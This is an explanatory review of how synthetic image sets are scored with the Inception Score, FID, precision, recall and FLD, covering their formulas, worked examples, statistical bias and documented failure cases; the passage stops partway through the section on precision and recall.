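# Agreement and reliability of FID, Inception Score, precision, recall and FLD as measures of synthetic image fidelity

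## What it means to score a set of synthetic images

A generative image model, or generator, is a neural network that learns from real images to produce new ones. A generator can produce any number of images, so researchers compare generators by drawing thousands of images from each (the synthetic set). They then calculate a score for how closely each synthetic set resembles a set of real images (the reference set).

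Five such numbers are in common use. The Inception Score (IS) measures how confidently an image classifier labels the synthetic images and how varied those labels are. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the distance between the synthetic and real images after a network has turned both into lists of numbers. Precision is the share of synthetic images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the synthetic ones. The Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) adds a penalty for copying. Papers often report several of these together. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026), for instance, reports FID, IS, precision and recall as its standard generative metrics. This raises the questions of whether the five scores rank the same image sets in the same order and whether that order can be trusted.

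### Why researchers score samples

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* that judging one image is straightforward, because people can look at it and decide whether it seems real. A whole generator is much harder to judge. One that produced the same excellent picture of a dog every time would pass any inspection of a single image, and the fault would appear only when someone compared several of its images.

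Human judges can also grade generators, but this is expensive. Stein and colleagues paid more than 1,000 participants to look at images one at a time and call each real or fake. They collected 207,000 answers on 41 generators and graded each generator by the share of wrong answers. Few research groups can repeat that for every version of a model they train. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) adds that such studies are sensitive to their design. Human judges can also miss some faults, because a person looking for realism may well prefer a generator that has memorised its training images or one that covers only a narrow part of them, as Borji (2018) observed in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*.

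Test log-likelihood is an older measure from statistics. A generator defines a probability distribution over images, and the test log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to real images it never trained on. Researchers who work on density estimation still rely on this measure, which *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) calls the de facto standard, but they seldom use it to judge how images look.

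Part of the reason is that many generators supply no such probability. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell real images from fake ones, produces only images. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers can often calculate only a bound on the likelihood for some other families, including many diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step.

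The more serious trouble is that a good likelihood and good images need not go together. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, showed this with a short argument. Take an excellent density model *p* and a useless one *q* that produces only static. Build a mixture that draws from *p* one time in a hundred and from *q* otherwise. Now 99% of its images are static. Yet the mixture gives every real image **x** at least a hundredth of the probability that *p* gives it:

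log [0.01 *p*(**x**) + 0.99 *q*(**x**)] ≥ log *p*(**x**) − log 100

The loss in log-likelihood is at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). This would go unnoticed on the 32×32 colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, where the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. The opposite failure is just as easy to construct, since a lookup table of stored training images produces convincing pictures but has a very poor likelihood on test images.

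Trained models behave similarly to these contrived ones. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest likelihood. They found blank images, blurry images and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. They also found that blurring an image raises its likelihood. Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, combined two diffusion models, one tuned for appearance and one for likelihood, and used the likelihood model only for the last, almost imperceptible traces of noise. On CIFAR-10, giving the likelihood model the smallest such share improved likelihood from 3.21 to 3.09 bits per dimension (lower is better) and left FID unchanged. Likelihood is therefore a poor guide to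 visible quality, because imperceptible detail can change it this much.

One workaround is a Parzen window estimate, which builds a density from the generated images by centring a small Gaussian bump on each. When Theis and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, it ranked a crude model that had merely clustered the training images above samples from the true distribution, with scores of 313 and 243 nats. FLD also builds a density on samples, but measures distances between features instead of pixels.

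### The scoring pipeline

Most sample-based scores follow the same routine, which begins with choosing a synthetic set and a reference set. For FID, the synthetic set commonly contains 50,000 images. The reference set can be the training images or images held out from training. This choice matters because a generator that copied its training images would look perfect when scored against them.

The next step is to resize the images, because the network that will process them expects a fixed size, which is 299×299 pixels for Inception-v3. A photograph 1,024 pixels wide has to shrink, and an image of a digit 28 pixels wide has to grow more than tenfold in each direction. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that common software libraries shrink the same image differently, that some of them leave jagged artefacts, and that these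 differences affect the final score.

Then a feature extractor, a trained network, turns each image into a list of numbers called its feature vector. This step is needed because pixels are a bad basis for comparing images. Theis and colleagues cut a 28×28 window out of each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, slid the window diagonally one pixel at a time, and looked for the closest match to the shifted image among the originals. In one of their examples, a shift of two pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice, made a different image the closest match. A good feature extractor places images that look alike near one another, even if their pixels differ. Using these scores means assuming that the extractor does this, and much of the argument over them is about whether that assumption holds.

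Every image is now a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and each set is a cloud of points. The last step is to compare the clouds, which FID, precision, recall and FLD do in different ways. The Inception Score instead uses class probabilities and needs no reference set.

*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026), for example, resizes real and synthetic images of skin lesions to 512×512 pixels, passes them through two feature extractors, Inception-v3 and DINOv2, and stores the resulting vectors. It then calculates the Fréchet distance in each feature space.

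Inception-v3 is the default extractor. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. It takes a colour image of 299×299 pixels, condenses it to 2,048 numbers, and converts those into 1,000 class probabilities. FID uses the 2,048 numbers, and the Inception Score uses the probabilities.

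DINOv2 is the alternative researchers propose most often. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained it without labels on 142 million varied images, aiming for features that work on new kinds of images without further training. The skin-lesion study uses a version that describes each image with 768 numbers.

### Fidelity, diversity and novelty

A set of synthetic images can lack fidelity, diversity or novelty, and these failures are largely independent. Generators trained on MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, could show each one. A generator that produces all ten digits in many handwritings, but always blurred, lacks fidelity because its individual images do not closely resemble real ones. A generator that produces only crisp, believable sevens lacks diversity because it misses most of the variety of the real digits. A generator that reproduces its training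 digits unchanged has excellent fidelity and diversity but no novelty.

Jiralerspong and colleagues group the three under the name "trichotomy" and call a generator that copies its training images a *copycat*. They argue that such a model, besides being useless, leaks its training images, which is a problem when those are medical scans or copyrighted pictures.

A single number cannot show which of these failures has occurred. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sketch of three generators scored against the same reference set. One does well on both fidelity and coverage, one covers all the real data but adds many unrealistic images, and one stays close to the real data but leaves much of it uncovered. A symmetric distance such as FID ranks the good generator first but does not show what is wrong with the other two, which need different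 remedies.

Scores that respond to different failures can therefore disagree without either being wrong. If one score ranks the sevens generator above the blurry one and another reverses the order, they may be measuring different things. Disagreement is more worrying when it comes from the way the scores are measured.

### Bias, variance and rank correlation

A score calculated from a finite number of images is an estimate, and it can differ from the true value because of variance or bias. Variance is the scatter from one measurement to the next. Bias is the gap between the average of many measurements and the true value, and repeating the measurement at the same sample size does not remove it.

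Vashist and colleagues show how FID can be biased. They took real ImageNet training images, treated them as the output of a perfect generator, and calculated their FID against the full training set of about 1.2 million images. The FID was 4.13 with 10,000 images, 1.37 with 30,000, and 0.85 with 50,000. The images were equally real each time, and the true distance was zero because both sets came from the same source. FID cannot fall below zero, so no underestimates could offset these overestimates, and averaging over many fresh samples of 10,000 images would never bring the result down to zero.

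In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured how much FID varies by chance. They trained the same generator 25 times, changing only the random seeds, and drew ten synthetic sets from each trained network. The average FID was 34.74. The standard deviation was about 0.14 between sets drawn from the same network and about 0.44 between training runs. The highest and lowest of the 250 scores differed by 2.10 points.

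Bias can distort a ranking of generators only if it differs between them, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the order. FID's bias differs between generators, according to an earlier proof that Dufour and colleagues cite.

To say how far two scores agree on an order, researchers use a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1. Suppose one score ranks four generators A, B, C, D from best to worst. A second score with the same order has a rank correlation of 1 with it, and one with the order D, C, B, A has −1. The common version, Spearman's, takes the difference *d* between the two ranks of each generator, squares the differences and adds them up. For *n* generators the formula is

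ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

which for four generators comes to 1 − Σ*d*²/10. If the second score has B, A, C, D, two generators have moved by one place each, the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. If it has B, C, D, A, the former winner has dropped three places and the others have risen by one, the sum is 12 and the correlation is −0.2, even though B, C and D are still in their old order.

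Ranks run from best to worst, so they can be compared even though a high Inception Score is good and a high FID is bad. They don't reflect how far apart the scores are, so a tiny difference between two generators counts as much as an enormous one. In short lists, a high rank correlation can easily arise by chance. Four generators can be ranked in only 24 orders, and four of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so two unrelated scores would agree that well one time in six. The correlation is more informative for longer lists. When Dufour and colleagues ranked their 25 networks by FID before and after tuning a setting of the sampling process, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.73, and eight networks had moved by five places or more.

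### Private image synthesis

Differentially private image synthesis produces artificial versions of sensitive image collections. It adds random noise, usually during training, so that the result reveals very little about any one person's image. Its benchmarks use small images, such as the 28×28 grayscale digits of MNIST and the 32×32 colour images of CIFAR-10, which are very different from the large photographs Inception-v3 was built for.

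*DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the fidelity scores reported in the original papers on thirteen private methods. Eleven papers reported FID, and two of those also reported the Inception Score. The other two gave no fidelity score. None reported precision, recall or FLD. Gong and colleagues calculated all five scores for thirteen generators (twelve methods, one of them in two versions) on seven datasets, with 60,000 synthetic images for each dataset, so the scores can be compared on the same images.

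## Inception Score and FID: definitions and blind spots

The Inception Score and FID are the oldest of the five scores, and both can give the same value to image sets with very different faults.

### The Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) proposed the Inception Score in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* as an alternative to human judges. They had asked paid online workers to tell generated images from real ones, and found that feedback on their mistakes made the workers better at spotting flaws, so the same generator looked worse.

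Their automatic score starts from two expectations. If an image shows a recognisable object, an Inception network should strongly favour one class. If the set is varied, the network should favour different classes for different images. For each image **x**, the network produces a list of class probabilities, written *p*(y|**x**). The average of these lists over the whole set is *p*(y). The score measures how far the individual lists lie from the average, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two lists of probabilities *p* and *q*:

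KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ)

This is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they move apart. For a set of *N* images, the Inception Score is the exponential of the average divergence:

IS = exp[ (1/*N*) Σᵢ KL( *p*(y|**x**ᵢ) ‖ *p*(y) ) ]

The exponential is there only to make the values easier to compare.

Suppose a classifier knows just two classes, cat and dog. It gives half the images the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9), so the average is (0.5, 0.5). Each image then has a divergence of 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.368, and the score is exp(0.368), or about 1.44. Other sets give other results:

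| Predictions for the images | Average prediction | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Half (0.9, 0.1), half (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.44 |
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| All (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| All (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 |

A set of unrecognisable images and a set that contains nothing but clear cats both score 1, the lowest possible value.

Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, showed that the logarithm of the score is a difference between two entropies:

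log IS = H(y) − H(y|**x**)

Entropy measures uncertainty. H(y) is the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when the set covers many classes evenly. H(y|**x**) is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is low when the network is confident. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, H(y) is at most log 1,000 and H(y|**x**) is at least zero, so the score lies between 1 and 1,000.

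A poor generator can reach the maximum Inception Score of 1,000 by storing one picture for each class, chosen so that the network is certain of the label, and outputting those 1,000 pictures over and over. Every individual prediction is then certain, and the average prediction is perfectly even across the classes. The score can therefore show whether a generator misses whole classes, but not whether it lacks variety within them, because fifty copies of one goldfish count as much as fifty different goldfish. The formula also uses no real images, so the score does not directly measure whether the synthetic set resembles the images the generator learned from.

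To test the Inception Score against human judgement, Salimans and colleagues showed workers an equal mix of real CIFAR-10 images and images from their best generator. The workers labelled 78.7% of them correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers kept only the 1% of samples that scored highest, accuracy fell to 71.4%, so high-scoring images were harder to tell from real ones. But this test compared images from a single generator, and the score is mainly used to rank different generators. For that use, Salimans and colleagues relied on their own impression that the score matched image quality across several versions of their model. They recommended it only as a "rough guide" and warned that optimising it directly would produce adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier gives a wrong or overconfident answer.

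### Objections from 2018

Barratt and Sharma published their critique when the Inception Score was the most widely used measure for image generators. They tested the warning about adversarial examples by taking images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and adjusting the pixels in small steps, each in the direction that raised the probability of a chosen class. For each new image, they targeted the next of the 1,000 classes. The altered images looked no more natural than the originals but scored about 900. The same procedure reached 986 when it started from random noise. The best published generators scored around 10, and 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet scored between 63 and 66, depending on the version of the network.

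Researchers would not present such images as a success, but many used the score to choose a model's settings or to decide when to stop training. Barratt and Sharma argued that this also optimises the score, only more slowly.

They also gave an example in which the true distribution does not get the best Inception Score. The real data are numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves centred at −1 and 1, and the classifier predicts which curve each number came from. Many real numbers lie near zero, where the classifier gives both curves similar probabilities, and this lowers the score. If a generator outputs only enormous negative and positive numbers, the classifier assigns each one to a curve with near certainty. The generator then gets the maximum score of 2, although its output looks nothing like the data.

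The Inception Score also depends on which version of the Inception network researchers use. Barratt and Sharma ran the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images through three versions, all of which classified between 75% and 78% of ImageNet validation images correctly. The scores were 9.74, 10.85 and 11.24. A gap that large could account for many of the improvements that papers reported at the time.

The network's classes also fit CIFAR-10 poorly. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including cat, ship and truck, but the ten that the network predicted most often for CIFAR-10 images included milk can, threshing machine and fox squirrel. ImageNet divides cats into breeds, so the network spread the probability of "cat" over several classes, and its predictions appeared uncertain even when the image was clear. Barratt and Sharma measured this uncertainty on a scale from 0 to about 10 bits and found averages of 1.97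 for ImageNet photographs, 4.66 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 6.51 for random pixels. By this measure, real CIFAR-10 images are closer to noise than to ImageNet, which undermines the idea that a confident prediction indicates a good image. They concluded that researchers should use the original score only for generators trained on ImageNet.

Some of the Inception Score's faults are easy to fix. Researchers usually split 50,000 images into ten groups, calculated the score for each and took the average. Barratt and Sharma pointed out that the 5,000 images in each group are too few to estimate the frequencies of 1,000 classes. They proposed calculating the average prediction over the whole set and dropping the exponential. Even with these changes, the formula does not use real images.

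Papers still report the Inception Score in 2026, but usually alongside FID, which replaced it as the main measure long ago. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) called FID the primary tool for tracking progress and a clear improvement on the Inception Score, because FID compares generated images with real ones.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, a paper mainly about a method of training GANs. They wanted a score that used real images as well as generated ones. In principle, two distributions are identical only if a complete family of averages is the same for both. Heusel and colleagues used only the mean of each feature and the covariance "for practical reasons". The covariance records how widely each feature varies and how each pair of features varies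 together. They then treated the real and the generated feature vectors each as a Gaussian, or multidimensional bell curve. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the fewest further assumptions.

If the reference set has mean **μ**ᵣ and covariance matrix Σᵣ, and the synthetic set has mean **μ**ₛ and covariance matrix Σₛ, then

FID = ‖**μ**ᵣ − **μ**ₛ‖² + Tr( Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½ )

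where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The mean term adds up the squared gaps between 2,048 pairs of averages, one pair for each Inception-v3 feature. The covariance term is zero if the two clouds have the same shape. It grows if one is wider than the other in some direction, or if features that vary independently in one set vary together in the other.

Two features are enough to show how correlation affects FID. Suppose both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both sets, but they are uncorrelated in the reference set and have a correlation of 0.8 in the synthetic set. The FID is about 0.42, even though each feature matches the reference set when considered on its own.

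FID is named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. As Wu (2026) recounts in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, Fréchet published a general theory of distances between mathematical objects in 1906, and in 1957 studied a distance between probability distributions that his friend Paul Lévy had proposed. This distance is also called the Wasserstein-2 distance, and the formula above gives its square for two Gaussians. FID can be pictured as the smallest possible average squared distance that points travel when one cloud of points is moved onto another.

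With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations:

FID = (μᵣ − μₛ)² + (σᵣ − σₛ)²

Suppose a reference set has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator with the right standard deviation but a mean of 0.5 has an FID of 0.5² = 0.25, because every point has to move by 0.5 to match the reference. A generator with the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.5 or 0.5 also has an FID of 0.25. Points far from the centre then have to move further than points near it, but the average squared distance is the same.

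One of these generators is consistently off target, one is too scattered and one is too uniform. FID gives all three the same score because it adds up squared differences of every kind. *What FID Hides* (2026) proposes an additional score, ZID, partly to show whether a synthetic set is too spread out or too concentrated, when the data allow it.

### Sets that share a mean and covariance

Two sets can also differ in ways that don't affect FID. For example, suppose a reference set contains numbers from a standard normal distribution, while half the numbers in a synthetic set are exactly −1 and half are exactly 1. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the FID between them is zero, even though their histograms would look obviously different.

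Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, made the same point in two dimensions. Their reference distribution is a single round Gaussian cloud centred on the origin, and their comparison distribution is four smaller clouds above, below, left and right of the origin. As they moved the four clouds outwards, they made each one tighter to keep the overall mean and covariance the same. If the reference cloud has variance σ² in each direction and the small clouds sit at a distance λ from the origin, each small cloud must have variance σ² − λ²/2 (*Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID*, 2024).

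With σ = 1 and λ = 1.4, each small cloud has a variance of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the points form four tight clusters around an empty centre. About a third of the reference points lie within 0.9 of the origin, but almost none of the points in the four clouds do. The Fréchet distance calculated from the means and covariances is still exactly zero. Jayasumana and colleagues found that it stayed at zero for all seven arrangements they tried, while a distance that makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions rose steadily from 0 to 244.9.

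There is good reason to think that real image features are not Gaussian. Inception-v3 learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, so its features tend to form clusters. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on synthetic medical images, adds that the network's ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, also regularly break the Gaussian assumption. Jayasumana and colleagues ran three standard statistical tests on the Inception features of 30,000 images from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. All three tests rejected a Gaussian distribution. In one, the result was 19,023 standard deviations from the value expected for Gaussian data.

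It is harder to tell how much departures from a Gaussian matter, because tests on 30,000 images can detect small ones, and a rejection does not show how misleading a particular FID is. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, calls the Gaussian approximation reasonable for natural images, though perhaps not for images unlike those the network was trained on. FID is also well defined without assuming that the features are Gaussian. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) describes the usual practice for non-Gaussian features, which is to compare the two Gaussians that have the same means and covariances as the data. An FID of zero then means only that the means and covariances match, so the two sets of images may still differ.

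Jayasumana and colleagues also compared FID with human opinion, using two versions of Muse, a model that generates images from text in a series of refinement steps. One version ran all its steps and the other stopped early, which made its images worse. For each of 1,633 prompts, three raters compared an image from each version. They preferred the full version 92.5% of the time and the shortened one 6.9% of the time, but FID was better for the shortened version (18.42) than for the full one (21.40).

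The Gaussian assumption probably doesn't fully explain this reversal. The shortened version also scored better on the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses the same Inception features but doesn't treat them as Gaussian, and on a variant of FID that corrects for finite-sample bias. The replacement that Jayasumana and colleagues propose matched the raters' judgments, but it changes both the feature extractor and the distance, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

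### FID and the quality of individual images

The Muse result is one of several cases in which better-looking images had a worse FID. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, looked for a pattern in such cases. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model, and varied the number of steps between 15 and 50. More steps generally raised the images' scores on ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. They calculated FID against six reference sets, using each set's own captions or prompts to generate the images.

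The effect of more steps on FID depended on the reference set. FID improved on two collections of faces, CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, but got worse on ImageNet and on two sets of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr30K. The result on MJHQ-30K was between these two patterns.

In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (October 2026), Lee and Kim define per-image quality as the average, over a generator's images, of a score that judges each image separately. They call it a sign reversal when a change improves this average but makes FID worse. With COCO as the reference set, Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows a sign reversal with more steps and also with stronger guidance, which makes images follow the prompt more closely.

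Their method splits FID into parts. In the picture of moving one cloud onto the other, each reference point **x** travels to a destination *T*(**x**), and FID is the average squared length of these journeys. A journey through 2,048-dimensional space can be broken down into movements along perpendicular directions, just as a walk across a city can be broken down into so many streets north and so many east. For a direction **w**, given as a vector of length 1, the contribution to FID is

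FD(**w**) = E[ (**w** · (**x** − *T*(**x**)))² ]

where E stands for the average over the reference Gaussian. By Pythagoras' theorem, the contributions along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to exactly the FID. Lee and Kim chose the directions so that the leading one accounts for as much of the FID as possible, the next for as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

Images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated in 50 steps from 30,000 COCO captions had an FID of 14.6. One of the 2,048 directions in the Inception feature space accounted for 24.0% of it, and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%.

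A direction in feature space has no obvious meaning, so Lee and Kim used CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common space, to interpret the leading direction. They listed 24 photographic concepts, such as brightness, crowd density and depth of field, and used CLIP to find the COCO images at either extreme of each. The difference between the average Inception features of the two groups gave a direction for each concept. They then looked for a combination of concepts that came close to the leading direction. The best match, dominated by simplicity of composition, had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. This direction runs from cluttered scenes with many objects to clean pictures of a single subject. The generated images were 0.69 standard deviations closer to the simple end than the COCO photographs were.

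In the next experiment, which used the same directions, raising the number of steps from 15 to 50 widened the gap in simplicity from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations. The leading direction accounted for 66% of the increase in FID, and the next two for only 3% and 2%. Adding steps therefore made FID worse largely because the images, already tidier than COCO's busy snapshots, became tidier still. This is a real difference from the reference set, but it does not mean that any individual image looks worse.

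It also explains the results on the other reference sets. Extra steps moved the average generated image in a similar direction in all six comparisons. This took it away from the real images in COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, so FID rose, but towards those in the two face sets, so FID fell. On MJHQ-30K the average also moved away, but small improvements along many other directions cancelled this out and FID barely changed.

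"Simplicity of composition" is an approximate label. When Lee and Kim measured the simplicity concept on its own, it accounted for 39% of the increase in FID, compared with 66% for the direction they named after it. The experiments on images used only one generator, and the evidence that quality improved came from ImageReward, an automatic score that may have faults of its own. The main finding also held when DINOv2 features were used instead of Inception-v3 features. The leading direction again corresponded mainly to simplicity, although it accounted for a smaller share of the distance, 14.0%.

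Researchers often accept a method that speeds up a generator if it does not raise FID, because they infer that image quality has not suffered. Lee and Kim point out that this inference fails where sign reversals occur. On COCO, such a method could lower FID while producing worse images.

### Where FID remains useful

FID works best when changes that move images away from the reference set also make them worse. Heusel and colleagues tested it under these conditions by damaging photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, in six ways: adding random noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, or scattered black and white pixels, and replacing up to 75% of the faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose with every increase in damage in all six cases. A distance they derived from the Inception Score should also have risen, but it sometimes fluctuated, stayed flat or fell. Using faces probably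 put the Inception Score at a disadvantage, since it relies on ImageNet's object classes.

*WaiT for the Signal* (2026) tested a variant of FID against human ratings on PIPAL, a benchmark that pairs original images with distorted versions and contains about 1.13 million human judgments. Across 116 groups of distortions, the variant had a correlation of 0.695 with the average human rating and a rank correlation of 0.656. This agreement is substantial, but the variant could still disagree with human ratings in many individual cases. As in the CelebA experiment, the images were damaged versions of known originals, whereas the images in Lee and Kim's study differed from COCO in composition, which need not be a defect.

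FID also has practical advantages. It is inexpensive, anyone with the same images and software can reproduce it, and new results can be compared with years of earlier ones. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) lists several objections to FID, but defends automatic scores of this kind as an essential baseline, often indispensable where large studies with human judges are impractical. Lee and Kim also consider a single number useful because it makes models easy to compare and so encourages competition.

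*Metric Hub* recommends FID for comparing models or successive versions of one model, provided that researchers process both sets of images identically. It advises against treating any FID value as good in itself, since what counts as good depends on the data and the task.

Lee and Pak recommend FID for reference sets whose images resemble one another, such as FFHQ. On the two sets of faces, changes in FID closely followed changes in precision. On COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, they followed recall more closely, so FID could get worse while precision improved. For varied sets like these, Lee and Pak advise researchers to also report how densely the reference images cluster in feature space and over how many directions they spread. Density explained about 71% of the differences in how FID responded to extra steps, though that figure is rough because there were only six reference sets.

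## Precision and recall: separating fidelity from diversity

A generator that makes poor images can have the same FID as one that makes good images with too little variety. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) show two GANs trained on MNIST, both with an FID of 49. One produces clear images of only some digits, while the other produces poor images of all ten. A digit classifier's average confidence was 96.7% on the first GAN's images and 88.6% on the second's.

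Sajjadi and colleagues found the same ambiguity with real photographs. Their reference set contained five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A comparison set with only four of those classes and another with all five plus an extra one had similar FIDs, so FID alone could not show whether a class was missing or added. They therefore proposed two numbers, precision to measure fidelity and recall to measure diversity.

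### The 2018 version: a curve

Suppose half the real images are cats and half are dogs, and a generator makes only cats, all of them perfect. Its precision is 1 because every image is realistic, and its recall is 0.5 because the dogs, half of the real images, are missing.

It is harder to score a generator that makes 90% cats and 10% dogs. Either it makes too many cats, which is a fault of precision, or it makes too few dogs, which is a fault of recall. Sajjadi and colleagues leave this choice open by calculating a whole curve of possible pairs. If *P* is the real distribution and *Q* the generator's, then *Q* has precision α at recall β when both contain a common part μ:

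*P* = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and *Q* = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

Here ν_P is what the generator misses and ν_Q is what it adds wrongly. The best available pairs come from a simple formula, in which ω runs over the categories and λ is any positive number:

α(λ) = Σ min(λ*P*(ω), *Q*(ω)) and β(λ) = α(λ)/λ

In the example, λ = 1.8 gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.56. All the generator's output then counts as valid, and the only error is missing dogs. Setting λ = 0.2 gives a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1. Only a fifth of the output then counts as a half-and-half mix, and the rest is surplus cats. Setting λ = 1 gives 0.6 for both.

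Because real images do not come in a few neat categories, Sajjadi and colleagues pool the Inception-v3 features of the real and synthetic images, sort them into 20 clusters and compare the share of each set that falls into each cluster. The clustering is partly random, so they repeat it several times and average the resulting precision-recall curves. To compare many generators, they reduce each curve to two numbers: F₈, which gives more weight to recall, and F₁⸝₈, which gives more weight to precision.

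The curves for the two MNIST generators cross at a recall of about 0.6. The generator with the clear digits has higher precision below that recall, and the generator with all ten digits has higher precision above it.

### The 2019 version: balls around each image

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found that the curve method could fail badly under truncation, which restricts a generator's random input so that its images become better but more alike. Precision should then rise, but the curve method's estimate fell. They attributed the fall to truncation packing many synthetic images into a small area of feature space, where they can form a cluster containing no real images.

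Their alternative asks only whether an image lies inside the region that the other set occupies. This is the version most people now mean by precision and recall. The calculation of precision has five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of real and synthetic images and turn each into a feature vector.
2. For each real image, measure the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other real images.
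3. Draw a ball around the real image with that distance as its radius.
4. Treat all the balls together as the region of real images.
5. Count the share of synthetic images that lie inside at least one ball.

Recall exchanges the roles. The balls go around the synthetic images, and recall is the share of real images inside them. If **x**₁ to **x**_N are the real feature vectors, **y**₁ to **y**_M the synthetic ones, and *B*ₖ(**x**) the ball around **x**, then

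precision = (1/*M*) Σⱼ 1[ **y**ⱼ lies in *B*ₖ(**x**ᵢ) for at least one *i* ]

recall = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[ **x**ᵢ lies in *B*ₖ(**y**ⱼ) for at least one *j* ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The two versions are related: *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows that the 2019 scores can be written as the end points of suitably defined precision–recall curves.

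The number *k* sets the size of the balls. If *k* is too small, good synthetic images fall into gaps between the balls, and if it is too large, the balls cover areas with no real images. Raising *k* therefore raises both scores, and precision values calculated with different *k* are not comparable. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose *k* = 3 with 50,000 images from each set, because in their tests this usually kept the scores away from 0 and 1. They used features from VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, but Inception-v3 features gave very similar results.

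They tried the scores on four versions of StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces:

| Version | Synthetic faces | Precision and recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent, but very similar | High precision, low recall | Poor |
| B | Good, with more variety | Slightly lower precision, higher recall | Almost the same as D |
| C | Varied, some distorted | Lower precision, higher recall | Best |
| D | Varied, nearly all of low quality | Much lower precision, high recall | Almost the same as B |

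B and D had nearly the same FID, although few applications would favour D. Their precision differed clearly. BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, had a good FID but very low recall for images of lemons and broccoli. Real pictures of lemons differ little from one another, so the FID can be small even when the generator misses much of the variety that exists.

### How one outlier distorts the region

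The weakness of this method is easiest to see in one dimension. Take *k* = 1 and real points at 0, 1, 2 and 10. In one dimension, a ball is an interval:

| Real point | Distance to nearest real neighbour | Interval covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 to 18 |

The outlier at 10 has a ball of radius 8, so the real region stretches from −1 to 18. Synthetic points at 5 and 17 therefore count as faithful, even though they are 3 and 7 away from the nearest real point. A synthetic point at −1.5 is only 1.5 away from a real point but does not count. The rule is most lenient where real points are sparse and there is least evidence of what real images look like.

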